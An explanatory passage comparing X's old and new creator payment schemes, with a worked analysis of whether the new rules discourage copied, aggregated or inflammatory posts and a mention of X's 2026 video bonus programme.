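| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Audience needed to join | 5 million views in three months | 500,000 views by verified users in the main feed in 90 days, not counting replies |
| Other conditions | Paid subscription and 500 verified followers | The same, plus an application that X has to approve |
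| Views that count | Many kinds, with different weights | One per paying subscriber, in the main feed, with at least half of the post visible |
| Copied posts | Could earn money | Earn nothing |
| Collections of other people's posts | Could earn money | Earn nothing unless they add something substantial |

Commentary on other people's work counts as original if it adds a real perspective. Posts created or published automatically don't count, and members can lose their place for using bots to get views or for repeatedly asking readers to like and reply.

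Both schemes pay per reading, so X changed only which posts and which readers count. That can matter a lot, because copying breaks the balance that kept payment per reading from favouring bad posts in Usui and colleagues' simulation. In the earlier example, an author earned 0.25 for each chance to post, whatever the quality. Someone who copies excellent posts gets the readers without the work, so they can post at every chance instead of one in eight and earn 2 per chance.

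Refusing to pay for copies solves the problem only if X can recognise them. If a copier's only penalty is losing the payment for copies that X catches, copying earns 2 × (1 − the share caught). Honest writing would earn more only if X caught more than seven in eight copies, and even then copying would take less effort. The threat of removal from the programme makes copying less attractive, for the same reason that a large fine can work even if it is uncertain.

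The originality rule doesn't address people who write their own inflammatory posts. X excludes abusive and misleading content, but an original post that is merely infuriating can still earn its author money for every subscriber who sees it. X counts each subscriber only once per post, which at least removes the incentive to get the same people to view it repeatedly.

Neither scheme gives free riders much incentive to post, since someone who has never posted has no views and can't join. The money goes to people who already post to large audiences, many of whom would post anyway. X has also moved further from paying per reply, because views of replies don't count towards the audience a new member needs.

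It is too early to say whether the new rules improved anything. X changed the entry requirements, the posts that qualify and the views that count all at once, and it admits people by application. A before-and-after comparison couldn't separate these effects, even if the company published the figures. Most of the advertising and media executives Mercante interviewed said X wasn't a high priority for them.

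In November 2026, X also began offering invited users cash bonuses for posting videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches new bonus program for video creators*). This is closer to payment per post than its earlier payments were. Unlike the sites in the models, though, X chooses whom to invite, so it can stop inviting people who post junk.
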